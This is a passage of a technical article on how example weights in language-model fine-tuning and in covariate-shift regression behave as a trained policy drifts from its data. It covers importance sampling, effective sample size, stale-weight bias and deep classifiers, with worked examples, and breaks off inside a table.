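# Fixed and recomputed example weights when a trained policy moves away from its data

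## Example weights and a policy that moves away from its data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters on a smaller set of examples so that it can, for example, follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. At each step, an optimizer computes a loss, a number that falls as the model does better on the examples, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it.

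By default, every example counts equally. Many fine-tuning methods instead multiply each example's loss by a separate number, its *example weight*. Developers may compute the weights once, before training (*fixed weights*, "static" in much of the literature), or recompute them as the model changes (*recomputed weights*, also "dynamic", "adaptive" or "online"). The choice matters because the model soon differs from the one training started with, and some but not all weights depend on that difference. A closely related problem arises in importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another, and the statistical tools developed for it also apply here.

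### What a weight multiplies

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each demonstration consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ written by a person or another model. The loss of one demonstration is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current parameters $\theta$, so lowering the loss raises the probability of the response given the prompt. Giving a demonstration a weight of 2 has the same effect on the total loss as adding a second copy, and a weight of 0 removes it. Weights can also apply to single tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's text, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

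A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. Developers can train a separate reward model on such pairs or train the policy on them directly. The best-known direct method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). According to *Value Drifts* (2025), DPO scores a response by $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of an earlier model, used as a reference, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's, and the prompt term cancels because the loss uses only the difference between the scores. A weight on a pair therefore controls how strongly training pushes the two responses apart, but does not determine how probable either becomes.

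In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses itself and a scorer gives each one a reward. Training then raises or lowers the log-probability of each response in proportion to its *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. The advantage acts as an example weight, though an unusual one because it can be negative.

Training changes $\pi_\theta$ but not the stored responses. In *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026) use the term *policy drift* for the gap that opens when an optimizer takes several steps on one batch of the model's own responses. The term can also describe a policy's longer-term movement away from its initial state or from the *data-collecting policy*, which is the model, or mixture of models and people, that produced the training responses.

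During SFT, the policy's behaviour on the training prompts moves towards that of whoever wrote the demonstrations and away from that of the original model. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, through 5,000 steps of SFT on competition mathematics. Training loss fell throughout, from 1.85 to 0.04. Loss on held-out problems fell from 1.88 to 0.44 by step 1,000, then rose to 0.98. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, while accuracy on a set of science questions outside the training data fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between a changing policy and fixed labels. Ordinary overfitting would produce the same rise in held-out loss, so these numbers alone don't establish the cause, but they do show that a policy can move far from its starting point on a fixed dataset.

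### The importance-weighting identity

Let $q$ be the distribution that produced the data, $p$ the target distribution, and $f(y)$ any quantity whose average under $p$ is of interest, such as a loss. Multiplying and dividing by $q(y)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(y)] = \sum_y p(y)\,f(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[w(y)\,f(y)], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The ratio $w(y)$ is the *importance weight*. Suppose the data-collecting policy wrote short answers 80% of the time and long ones 20%, and the target is an even split. Short answers get weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the loss is 1 on short answers and 3 on long ones, the plain average loss over the data is 1.4. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 = 2, which is the average loss under the even split.

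The derivation divides by $q(y)$, so it needs $q(y) > 0$ wherever $p(y)f(y)$ is not zero, which is called the support condition. If the data-collecting policy never attempts a proof by induction, no weight on the proofs it did write can make up for that. Owen (2018) adds in the lecture *Monte Carlo* that when one divides by the sum of the weights, as people do when they know $p$ or $q$ only up to a constant, $q$ must be positive wherever $p$ is, even where $f$ is zero. A language model normally gives every string some tiny probability, so the support condition tends to hold formally. It fails outright when the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, and it fails in effect when the store holds only eight responses per prompt and none of them is the kind of solution that matters.

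Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, apply the identity to training when the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. They weight each training loss by the test density divided by the training density. For any fixed predictor, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. This holds for the model at every training step because the weight does not depend on the function $f$, which changes during training. As long as $p$ and $q$ both stay fixed, the initial weights remain correct however much the model changes.

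### Which parts of a weight move

Whether $p$ stays fixed depends on the terms in the weight. A typical weight in reinforcement learning on stored responses is $\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,A(y)$, where $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data and $A$ is the advantage. Only the numerator of the ratio contains $\theta$.

| Ingredient of a weight | Does it change as the policy trains? |
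|---|---|
| Reward or test result for a stored response | No, unless someone retrains or replaces the scorer |
| Probability under the data-collecting policy, recorded at sampling time | No |
| Probability under a frozen reference | No |
| Probability under the policy in training | Yes, at every update |
| Loss or entropy of the policy in training | Yes, at every update |

A weight's name does not reliably show what it is computed from. *Mind the Gap* (2025) trains on a mixture of rewritten and original demonstrations and defines an importance weight for each token as the current policy's probability of the token divided by the mixture's. Because the mixture's probability is hard to know, the method sets it to 1. The weight is then just the current policy's probability of the token, which changes at every step. *Mind the Gap* describes the resulting training as unbiased, but the importance-sampling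 identity does not guarantee this without the true denominator.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights have a price even when they are correct. The usual measure is the *effective sample size* (ESS), the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For weights 1, 1, 1, 1 it is 16/4 = 4. For weights 10, 1, 1, 1 it is 169/103, or about 1.6, because one example has 77% of the total weight and the other three do little to average out its noise. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the effective sample size.

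The formula comes from a variance calculation that Owen reproduces. If the values are independent with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights are constants, the weighted mean has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. A plain mean of $n$ values has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the formula. In Owen's example, 10,000 simulations of a software project, drawn from a badly chosen sampling distribution, had an ESS of 4.9, and a single run held 43% of the weight.

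The common remedy for large weights is to cap them, which is called truncation or clipping. Cutting the weight of 10 to 3 raises the ESS of the four examples from 1.6 to 3, but the weights then no longer equal $p/q$, so the estimate becomes biased. Dropping the weights gives the highest possible ESS but usually the wrong answer, so a high ESS does not show that the weights represent the intended target.

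Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) criticize the formula more strongly in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. Properly defined, effective sample size compares the variances of two estimators and depends on the function $f$ being averaged. The formula ignores $f$, so it gives a set of weighted samples the same value even when they estimate one average well and another very badly. It also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. In fine-tuning, the quantity to estimate is a gradient with one coordinate per parameter, and a single effective sample size has to summarize all the coordinates.

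The ESS can also be high when there is a more serious problem, as an example from *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows. In it, a sampler picks uniformly among a million items, and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss that item. Every draw then has weight 1/2, so the ESS is 1,000, the maximum, even though the estimate leaves out half the target's probability. A high ESS is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is sound, although a low one is still good reason to worry.

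### Long responses and the sample size they require

A language model's response is a sequence, and the importance weight of a sequence is a product. In reinforcement learning with responses from an older copy of the policy, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, build it up from the tokens:

$$w(y) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_T.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $r_t$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$, given the prompt and all earlier tokens, divided by the probability that the older copy gave it. Over 1,000 tokens, even a ratio of 1.01 per token compounds to $1.01^{1000}$, about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 compounds to about 0.00004. If a batch contains one response with weight 21,000 and seven with weight 1, its ESS is 1.0007.

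These figures hold only if all the small changes point the same way. If each token's ratio were 1.01 or 0.99 at random, most of the changes would cancel and the product would typically land between 0.7 and 1.3. But the changes from training aren't random. A policy that has learned to write out its intermediate steps has changed in the same direction at hundreds of places in a response, so on a response in that style, the ratios at those places fall on the same side of 1 and don't cancel.

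How many samples does a given gap require? Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the number is roughly

$$n \approx \exp\big(D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence in the exponent is the average log importance weight over draws from the target, not over the data. The result requires the log weight to stay close to this average when $y$ comes from the target. If the log weight typically fluctuates by $s$, a sample of size $\exp(D_{\text{KL}} + O(s))$ is enough, but with $\exp(D_{\text{KL}} - O(s))$ the estimate fails for some functions, including the constant function 1.

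One of their examples is easy to work out for 100 fair coin tosses, with the outcomes reweighted to represent 100 coins that land heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is about 8.2 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), which gives a sample size of about 3,700. The log weight fluctuates by about 3.9 nats, a factor of nearly 50 in either direction, so 3,700 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. The older rule, based on the variance of the weights, gives about 2.8 million. Owen points out that the explicit constants in the theorem are so large that a guarantee of 95% confidence needs $6.55 \times 10^{12}$ times the exponential of the KL divergence. The theorem is therefore useful for describing how fast the required sample size grows, but of little use for planning a dataset.

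Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed the gap between the two bounds for estimates of probabilities, especially small ones. The estimate converges, relative to the true value, if and only if the weight of a typical draw from the target, restricted to the event, becomes negligible compared with $n$. For policies, this suggests that the stored data set is too small if a single typical response from the target policy would carry a noticeable share of the total weight if it appeared there.

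KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a gap of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The number of responses needed for a single prompt grows as the exponential of that total, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats. When the target is the current policy, this number rises as the policy drifts, while the stored dataset stays the same size. The number doesn't change when the target is a fixed distribution.

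### What a recomputed weight optimizes

Methods that compute weights from the current model nearly always apply a *stop-gradient*, written $\text{sg}(\cdot)$: the software evaluates the weight with the current parameters and then treats it as a constant when it takes the gradient. One line of calculus shows the effect. By the chain rule $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, and therefore

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p.$$

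Some methods weight a token's log-probability by its current probability $p$, under stop-gradient. *InfoSFT* (2026) writes the objective of Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a widely used example, as $\text{sg}(p)\log p$. The gradient is $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, so although the code contains a weighted log-likelihood, the optimizer in effect maximizes $p$.

The two objectives treat unlikely tokens differently. For a demonstrated token with probability $p$, ordinary SFT pushes up the raw score (logit) with strength $1-p$, and the weighted version does so with strength $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$ these strengths are 0.99 and 0.0099, and at $p = 0.9$ they are 0.1 and 0.09. If a developer computes the weight once and keeps it, a token that starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.5 still has a weight of 0.01 and gets a push of 0.005. Recomputing the weight gives a push of 0.25, fifty times as much. Recomputing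 creates a feedback loop because a token that gains probability also gains weight.

The stop-gradient prevents training from pushing down demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability. Without it, the gradient of $p \log p$ is $(1 + \log p)\,\nabla p$, whose coefficient is negative when $p$ is below $1/e$, about 0.37. With it, training no longer optimizes the displayed loss, which is why Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, call such a loss a gradient surrogate. As a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.37, the displayed loss $-p\log p$ also rises, from 0.05 to 0.37, even though training is working as the developer intended.

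*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes example weights another way, by the target distribution that would produce the same gradient under ordinary, unweighted training. For the weight $p$, the target puts a share $p$ on the demonstrated token and a share $1-p$ on the model's current predictions, so it changes whenever the model does. A demonstrated token with probability 0.01 has a target of about 0.02, and one with probability 0.9 has a target of 0.99.

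Some papers motivate weights of this kind by rewriting SFT as an average over the model's own responses, which introduces a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of the response. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) cautions that this rewriting is only an aid to interpretation. Ordinary SFT computes its gradient directly from the demonstrations, without this factor.

In reinforcement learning, weighting each stored response by $\text{sg}(\pi_\theta/\mu)\,A$ and averaging over $\mu$ gives, by the same identity, the gradient $\sum_y A(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$. For given advantages, this is the gradient of the current policy's expected advantage. Without the ratio, training maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[A \log \pi_\theta]$, an advantage-weighted log-likelihood of the stored responses. Xie and colleagues give the difference between the two gradients as $\sum_y (\pi_\theta(y)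 - \mu(y))\,A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$. This difference is zero when the policy has not moved and grows as the policy drifts, which is why stale samples are a problem.

### Two questions for every weighting scheme

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that weighted SFT fits the distribution proportional to the sampler times the weight, $q(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)$. For example, if 80% of the answers in a dataset are short and 20% are long, giving short answers a weight of 1 and long ones a weight of 4 fits an even split. If the dataset is already evenly split, the same weights fit a distribution with 80% long answers. The target therefore depends on where the responses came from as well as on the weighting rule, so two groups that use the same formula on different data are training towards different policies.

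Example weights go out of date only if training changes the distribution they represent. If they represent a fixed population of users, or a frozen reference tilted towards high reward, weights computed before training remain valid. Recomputing them can at most correct a poor first estimate, and it risks adding noise. If the weights represent the current policy, they go out of date with the first update. Recomputing keeps them correct in expectation, but the effective sample size (ESS) shrinks as the policy drifts, and after enough drift only fresh responses help.

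Many methods fit neither description because their designers chose the weights for another purpose, such as reducing the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The sampler-times-weight rule still gives a target at each step, but if the weights are computed from the model being trained, the target depends partly on that model. A mistake that becomes more probable under the model can then also gain weight. The effect on the final model also depends on whether the model can fit every example at once or is misspecified and must fit some examples less well to fit others better.

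## Fixed weights in regression with a fixed target population

A lender usually has default records only for the customers it gave credit to, but it wants predictions for everyone who applies. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) uses this example to introduce the common problem of training a model on one population of inputs and then using it on another. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) analyses *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the inputs $x$ (the covariates) changes while the rule linking an input to its output $y$ stays the same. For a language model, this would mean that the mix of prompts changes while the right response to each prompt does not.

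The importance weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ now compares only the target and training distributions of the inputs. Weighting the inputs cannot correct for a change in the rule relating inputs to outcomes, such as when a recession makes the same applicants default more often. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) lists selection bias, data collected for generic use and reinforcement learning on another policy's data among the settings where covariate shift arises.

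### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Suppose the true rule is $y = x^2$, without noise, and the model is a straight line through the origin, $y = ax$. The training data contain the inputs $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ in equal numbers, with outputs 1 and 4. A slope of 1 fits the first point exactly and a slope of 2 fits the second, but no slope fits both. A model class that doesn't contain the true rule is *misspecified*, and here the best compromise depends on how often each input occurs. Setting the derivative of the average squared error to zero gives

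$$a = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\,x^3}{\sum_x p(x)\,x^2}.$$

Without weights, the slope is (1 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 1.80. A "low" target population has 90% of its inputs at $x = 1$, so the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at $x = 1$ and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 at $x = 2$, and the slope falls to 1.7/1.3, or 1.31. For a "high" target population with 90% of its inputs at $x = 2$, the two weights swap and the slope rises to 7.3/3.7, or 1.97.

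| Weights used in training | Slope | Squared error on the low target | Squared error on the high target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the low target | 1.31 | 0.28 | 1.73 |
| None | 1.80 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Correct for the high target | 1.97 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The weights 1.8 and 0.2 remain correct as long as the target stays low, even if the slope climbs from 0 to 1.31 during training.

If the target moves from low to high and the developer keeps the old weights, the error is 1.73. With no weights it would be 0.21, and with correct new weights it would be 0.10. The old weights already do worse than no weights once the share of inputs at $x = 2$ passes about 24%, up from the original 10%.

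Shimodaira showed that when the model is misspecified, weighting examples by the density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ minimizes the expected KL divergence between the true and predicted output distributions in the limit of large samples. Survey researchers use the same correction when they oversample some groups.

### When the model can represent the true rule

If the true rule is $y = 2x$ instead and everything else stays the same, the line with slope 2 passes through both points, so its error is zero whatever the weights are. All three weightings in the table therefore give a slope of 2, and a stale weight does no harm.

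Noise in the outputs doesn't alter this in large samples. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for models that predict a probability distribution over outputs. At any single input $x$, the true parameters $\theta^*$ achieve a higher expected log-likelihood than any other parameters $\theta$, or an equal one, because the difference is a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \ge 0.$$

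If $\theta^*$ is best at every input separately, it is also best on average over any population of inputs.

Weighting does still add variance. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ training points, the slope estimate has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w^2x^2 / (\sum w x^2)^2$. That is $0.40\,\sigma^2/n$ without weights, $1.01\,\sigma^2/n$ with the weights for the low target and $0.47\,\sigma^2/n$ with those for the high target. The low-target weights thus make the estimate two and a half times as variable, for no gain at all. (Both sets of weights have an effective sample size of 61% of $n$, which illustrates the earlier complaint that this measure ignores what is being estimated. The low-target weights are so much worse because they play down the points at $x = 2$, which tell us more about the slope.)

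Shimodaira found that, among weighted fits, uniform weights are optimal in large samples when the model is correct. This left open whether another kind of method might do better, and what happens at finite sample sizes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) answered both questions for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. Once the sample is large enough, no method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This result doesn't require the density ratio to have an upper limit, but the paper's guarantee for weighted fitting does.

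Under their result, covariate shift can still increase the error. In linear regression with $d$ inputs, if the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the target inputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ in every direction, the excess error is of order $(\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2 d)/n$, compared with $d/n$ when there is no shift. The fit requires more data as the target moves further away, and reweighting the data can't reduce that requirement.

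Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that they are "approximately" well-specified, or correct in this sense, but I'd be careful about relying on that claim.

 They themselves cite a proof that for kernel regression, whose flexibility grows with the data, the unweighted fit can be suboptimal under covariate shift.

A small experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fitted a flexible model, a sum of 50 Gaussian bumps, to a smooth curve, with 150 training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. Only three or four of the training inputs would typically lie above 2. The mean squared test error was 0.145 for the unweighted fit and 0.020 for a fit with moderated importance weights. Noise alone would give an error of 0.01. When data are that scarce, a model that could represent the true function may still behave like a misspecified one. In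 networks large enough to fit every training example exactly, however, the example weights can stop affecting the fit.

### The bias of stale weights

The damage done by old weights has a simple formula. Let $\ell_h(x)$ be the expected loss of a predictor $h$ at input $x$, and let $w_{\text{old}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ be the correct weights for the old and new targets. The true loss on the new target is $\mathbb{E}_q[w_{\text{new}}\,\ell_h]$, by the importance-weighting identity. A developer who keeps the old weights is measuring $\mathbb{E}_q[w_{\text{old}}\,\ell_h]$ instead, so the bias is

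$$\mathbb{E}_q[w_{\text{old}}\,\ell_h] - \mathbb{E}_q[w_{\text{new}}\,\ell_h] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(w_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{new}})\,\ell_h\big].$$

The line with slope 1.31 has a squared error of 0.095 at $x = 1$ and 1.917 at $x = 2$. After the target moves from low to high, the old weight minus the new one is 1.6 at $x = 1$ and −1.6 at $x = 2$. The average product of this weight difference and the squared error is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.095 − 0.5 × 1.6 × 1.917 = −1.46. The old weights give an error of 0.28, while the true error is 1.73.

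The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the two causes of the bias:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[(w_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{new}})\,\ell_h]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q[(w_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{new}})^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_h^2]}.$$

The first factor measures how far the weights have moved, and the second measures how large the losses are. Lu and colleagues use the same step to prove a bound on test error for a predictor trained with imperfect weights. In the example, the bound is 1.6 × 1.36 = 2.17, above the true value of 1.46.

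The bound can be tightened. Both sets of weights average 1 over the training distribution, so their difference averages zero, and subtracting a constant from the loss leaves the bias unchanged. The second factor can therefore be the standard deviation of the loss across inputs, which is 0.91 here. The bound becomes 1.6 × 0.91 = 1.46, which equals the true value because this example has only two inputs and they are equally common. The bias from stale weights is therefore limited by how much the predictor's loss varies across inputs.

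Training follows the gradient of the loss, and the same formula holds with the gradient in place of the loss. At slope 1.31, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the slope is 0.62 at $x = 1$ and −5.54 at $x = 2$. These average to zero under the old weights, so training stops, but they average −4.92 under the new weights, which is a strong push towards a steeper line. If the model is correct, the expected gradient at the true parameters is zero at every input, so its average stays zero even when the weights are wrong.

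### How much data the weights require

Cortes and colleagues measure the price of unequal weights by their second moment, $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$. It equals 1 plus the variance of the weights, and in large samples the effective sample size is about $n/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a predictor $h$ chosen in advance, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_w(h) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

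where $R(h)$ is the true loss on the target, $\hat{R}_w(h)$ the weighted average loss on the $n$ training examples and $M$ the largest possible weight. When training picks the best of a finite set of predictors, the logarithm of their number joins $\log(1/\delta)$ in both terms.

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.08 if all weights are 1, and 0.10 for weights of 1.8 and 0.2. If the second moment is 100, the square-root term alone is 0.77, and the guarantee is close to worthless for a loss that can't exceed 1. This isn't just slack in the proof. Cortes and colleagues also give a lower bound: under mild conditions, there is a fixed positive probability that the weighted estimate is off by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] - 1)/(4n)}$ for some predictor in the set. (The probability they can guarantee is only about 0.1%, so the bound says more about the rate than about a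 typical case.)

Weights often have no upper limit, for example when the training and target distributions are normal with equal width but different means. Cortes and colleagues show that learning still works if the weights' second moment is finite, although the margin in their simplest bound then shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$, a little more slowly than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. For normal distributions, the second moment is finite only if the training distribution's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. They tested ratios above and below this threshold on a two-dimensional classification task. At a ratio of 0.75, the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew, but at 0.3 it was no better than guessing, still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

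The paper's most useful theorem for stale weights covers training with any positive weight function $u$ in place of the correct $w$. The error of the estimate is at most the sum of two terms. One is the bias $|\mathbb{E}_q[(w-u)\,\ell_h]|$, which is the stale-weight formula again. The other depends on the second moment of $u$ times the loss and shrinks as the dataset grows. More data therefore reduces the noise from stale weights but not their bias. The theorem also gives a reason to deliberately choose slightly wrong weights when accepting a small bias greatly reduces the variance.

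### Flattened and relative weights

Raising each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which statisticians call *flattening*, is a simple way to make that trade. At $\lambda = 0$ every weight is 1, and at $\lambda = 1$ the correction is complete. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the high-target weights of 0.2 and 1.8 become 0.45 and 1.34, and the slope is 1.92. The error on the high target is 0.11, almost as good as the 0.10 from full weights, and the effective sample size rises from 61% to 80% of $n$.

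Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, work out the large-sample behaviour of flattened least squares. If the model is correct, every $\lambda$ converges to the same answer, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the least error. If the model is misspecified, a $\lambda$ below 1 can pull the fit away from the best one for the target, but the variance depends on $w^{2\lambda}$, so it tends to grow with $\lambda$. The best value depends on the noise, the size of the shift and the degree of misspecification, none of which the developer knows. Shimodaira chose the weights with an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss from the data. Zhang and colleagues fit the model at a range of exponents and average the results.

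They tested this on American birth records, using a linear model trained on 50 to 200 births from 2016 to predict birth weight in 2024. At every sample size, their average over exponents predicted best and full importance weighting predicted worse than no weighting. Capping the largest tenth of the weights barely helped. The density ratios were estimates, so errors in the weights may explain some of the poor predictions.

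Flattening can't repair such errors, because it starts from an estimate of the full ratio. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, proposed comparing the target with a mixture of the target and the training distribution:

$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha\,p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(x)}.$$

This *relative weight* can never exceed $1/\alpha$. For an input 1,000 times as common in the target as in the training data, the ordinary weight is 1,000, the flattened weight with $\lambda = 0.5$ is about 32, and the relative weight with $\alpha = 0.5$ is just under 2. The relative weight is also a smoother function of the input, so it is easier to estimate, and the method estimates it without first estimating the full ratio.

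Yamada and colleagues compared the options on motion-sensor recordings from an iPod touch. They trained the classifier on labelled recordings from 20 people, then used it to recognise the activities of a new user who had supplied only unlabelled recordings. The accuracies are averages over 100 runs.

| Task | No weights | Full weights | Flattened, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Relative, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
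| Walking or running | 80.3% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Walking or cycling | 88.0% | 85.4% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

Full weights gave a large gain on running and a loss on cycling, which Yamada and colleagues attribute to unstable estimates of the ratio. Relative weights did best on all three tasks, but they beat flattened weights by less than a percentage point on two of them.

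Capping is cruder and doesn't always help. In the two-dimensional task of Cortes and colleagues, with the ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect caps to help less when the large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation error.

Moderated weights also produce less error when the target moves. In the straight-line example, flattening the low-target weights with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a slope of 1.57. If the target stays low, the error is 0.37, compared with 0.28 for the full weights. If the target moves to high and the weights stay fixed, the error is 0.69, compared with 1.73 for the full weights. Even 0.69 is more than three times the error from using no weights.

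## Deep classifiers in which weights lose their effect

Unlike a straight line fitted to a curve, a large neural network can often fit every training example, which leaves no trade-off between examples for the weights to determine. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this case in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* and found that the weights matter early in training but that their effect then fades.

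### Class weights on cats and dogs

In their main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They multiplied the loss on one class by a constant, using 17 ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. For each ratio, they trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) from nine random starting points. In the early epochs, the share of test images the network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. By the end, Byrd and Lipton could not distinguish the results for most ratios from those of unweighted training.

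The networks also tended to agree about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random start. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 82% comes from majority votes over the nine starts, which remove some noise. Flipping the labels of 5% of the training images made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

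The pattern held for text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4 epochs.

Some common training choices changed the outcome:

| Choice | What it does | Effect of the weights late in training |
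|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | Adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters | Partly restored |
| Batch normalization | Rescales the values passed between layers | Still present after 1,000 epochs in a residual network, but not without the rescaling |
| Dropout | Switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step | Fades as before |
| Early stopping | Ends training before the network settles | Still present |

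Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about L2 regularization as a remedy because the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the target population. They had no firm explanation for batch normalization's effect.

Removing training images of one class, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, changed the final predictions, and weights didn't undo the change. Giving the images a small positive weight instead didn't have this effect.

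In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo and Truong (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with ratios up to 128:1 and three random starts. At around epoch 230, all the weighted models converged to labelling half the test images as dogs. L2 regularization again restored some of the weights' effect on balanced data, but it didn't help when one class had fewer training images.

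Vo and Truong also tested weights under covariate shift. The network had to tell animals from vehicles, and the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, differed between training and testing. Accuracy was about 50.3% with weights, without weights, and when they trained on data with no shift, which is close to guessing on a task that should be easy. They suspect that their dataset was unsuitable, and the result is little evidence of whether weights can correct covariate shift.

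### Why the effect fades

A problem with two training examples shows the mechanism. The negative example lies at $x = -1$ and the positive one at $x = 1$. The classifier computes a score $ax + b$ and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, so its boundary lies at $x = -b/a$. The positive example has weight $W$ and the negative one has weight 1. With the logistic loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct label, the total loss is

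$$W\log(1 + e^{-m_+}) + \log(1 + e^{-m_-}), \qquad m_+ = a + b, \quad m_- = a - b,$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ measure how far each score lies on the correct side of zero. Starting from $a = b = 0$ and taking very small gradient steps for a training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) gives

$$m_+ + e^{m_+} = 1 + 2Wt, \qquad m_- + e^{m_-} = 1 + 2t.$$

For large $t$, $m_-$ is about $\log(2t)$ and $m_+$ is about $\log(2t) + \log W$. The weight adds a constant to one score while both scores keep growing, so the boundary moves back towards the midpoint:

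$$-\frac{b}{a} \approx -\frac{\log W}{2\log(2t) + \log W}.$$

| Training time $t$ | Boundary, $W = 1$ | Boundary, $W = 10$ | Boundary, $W = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
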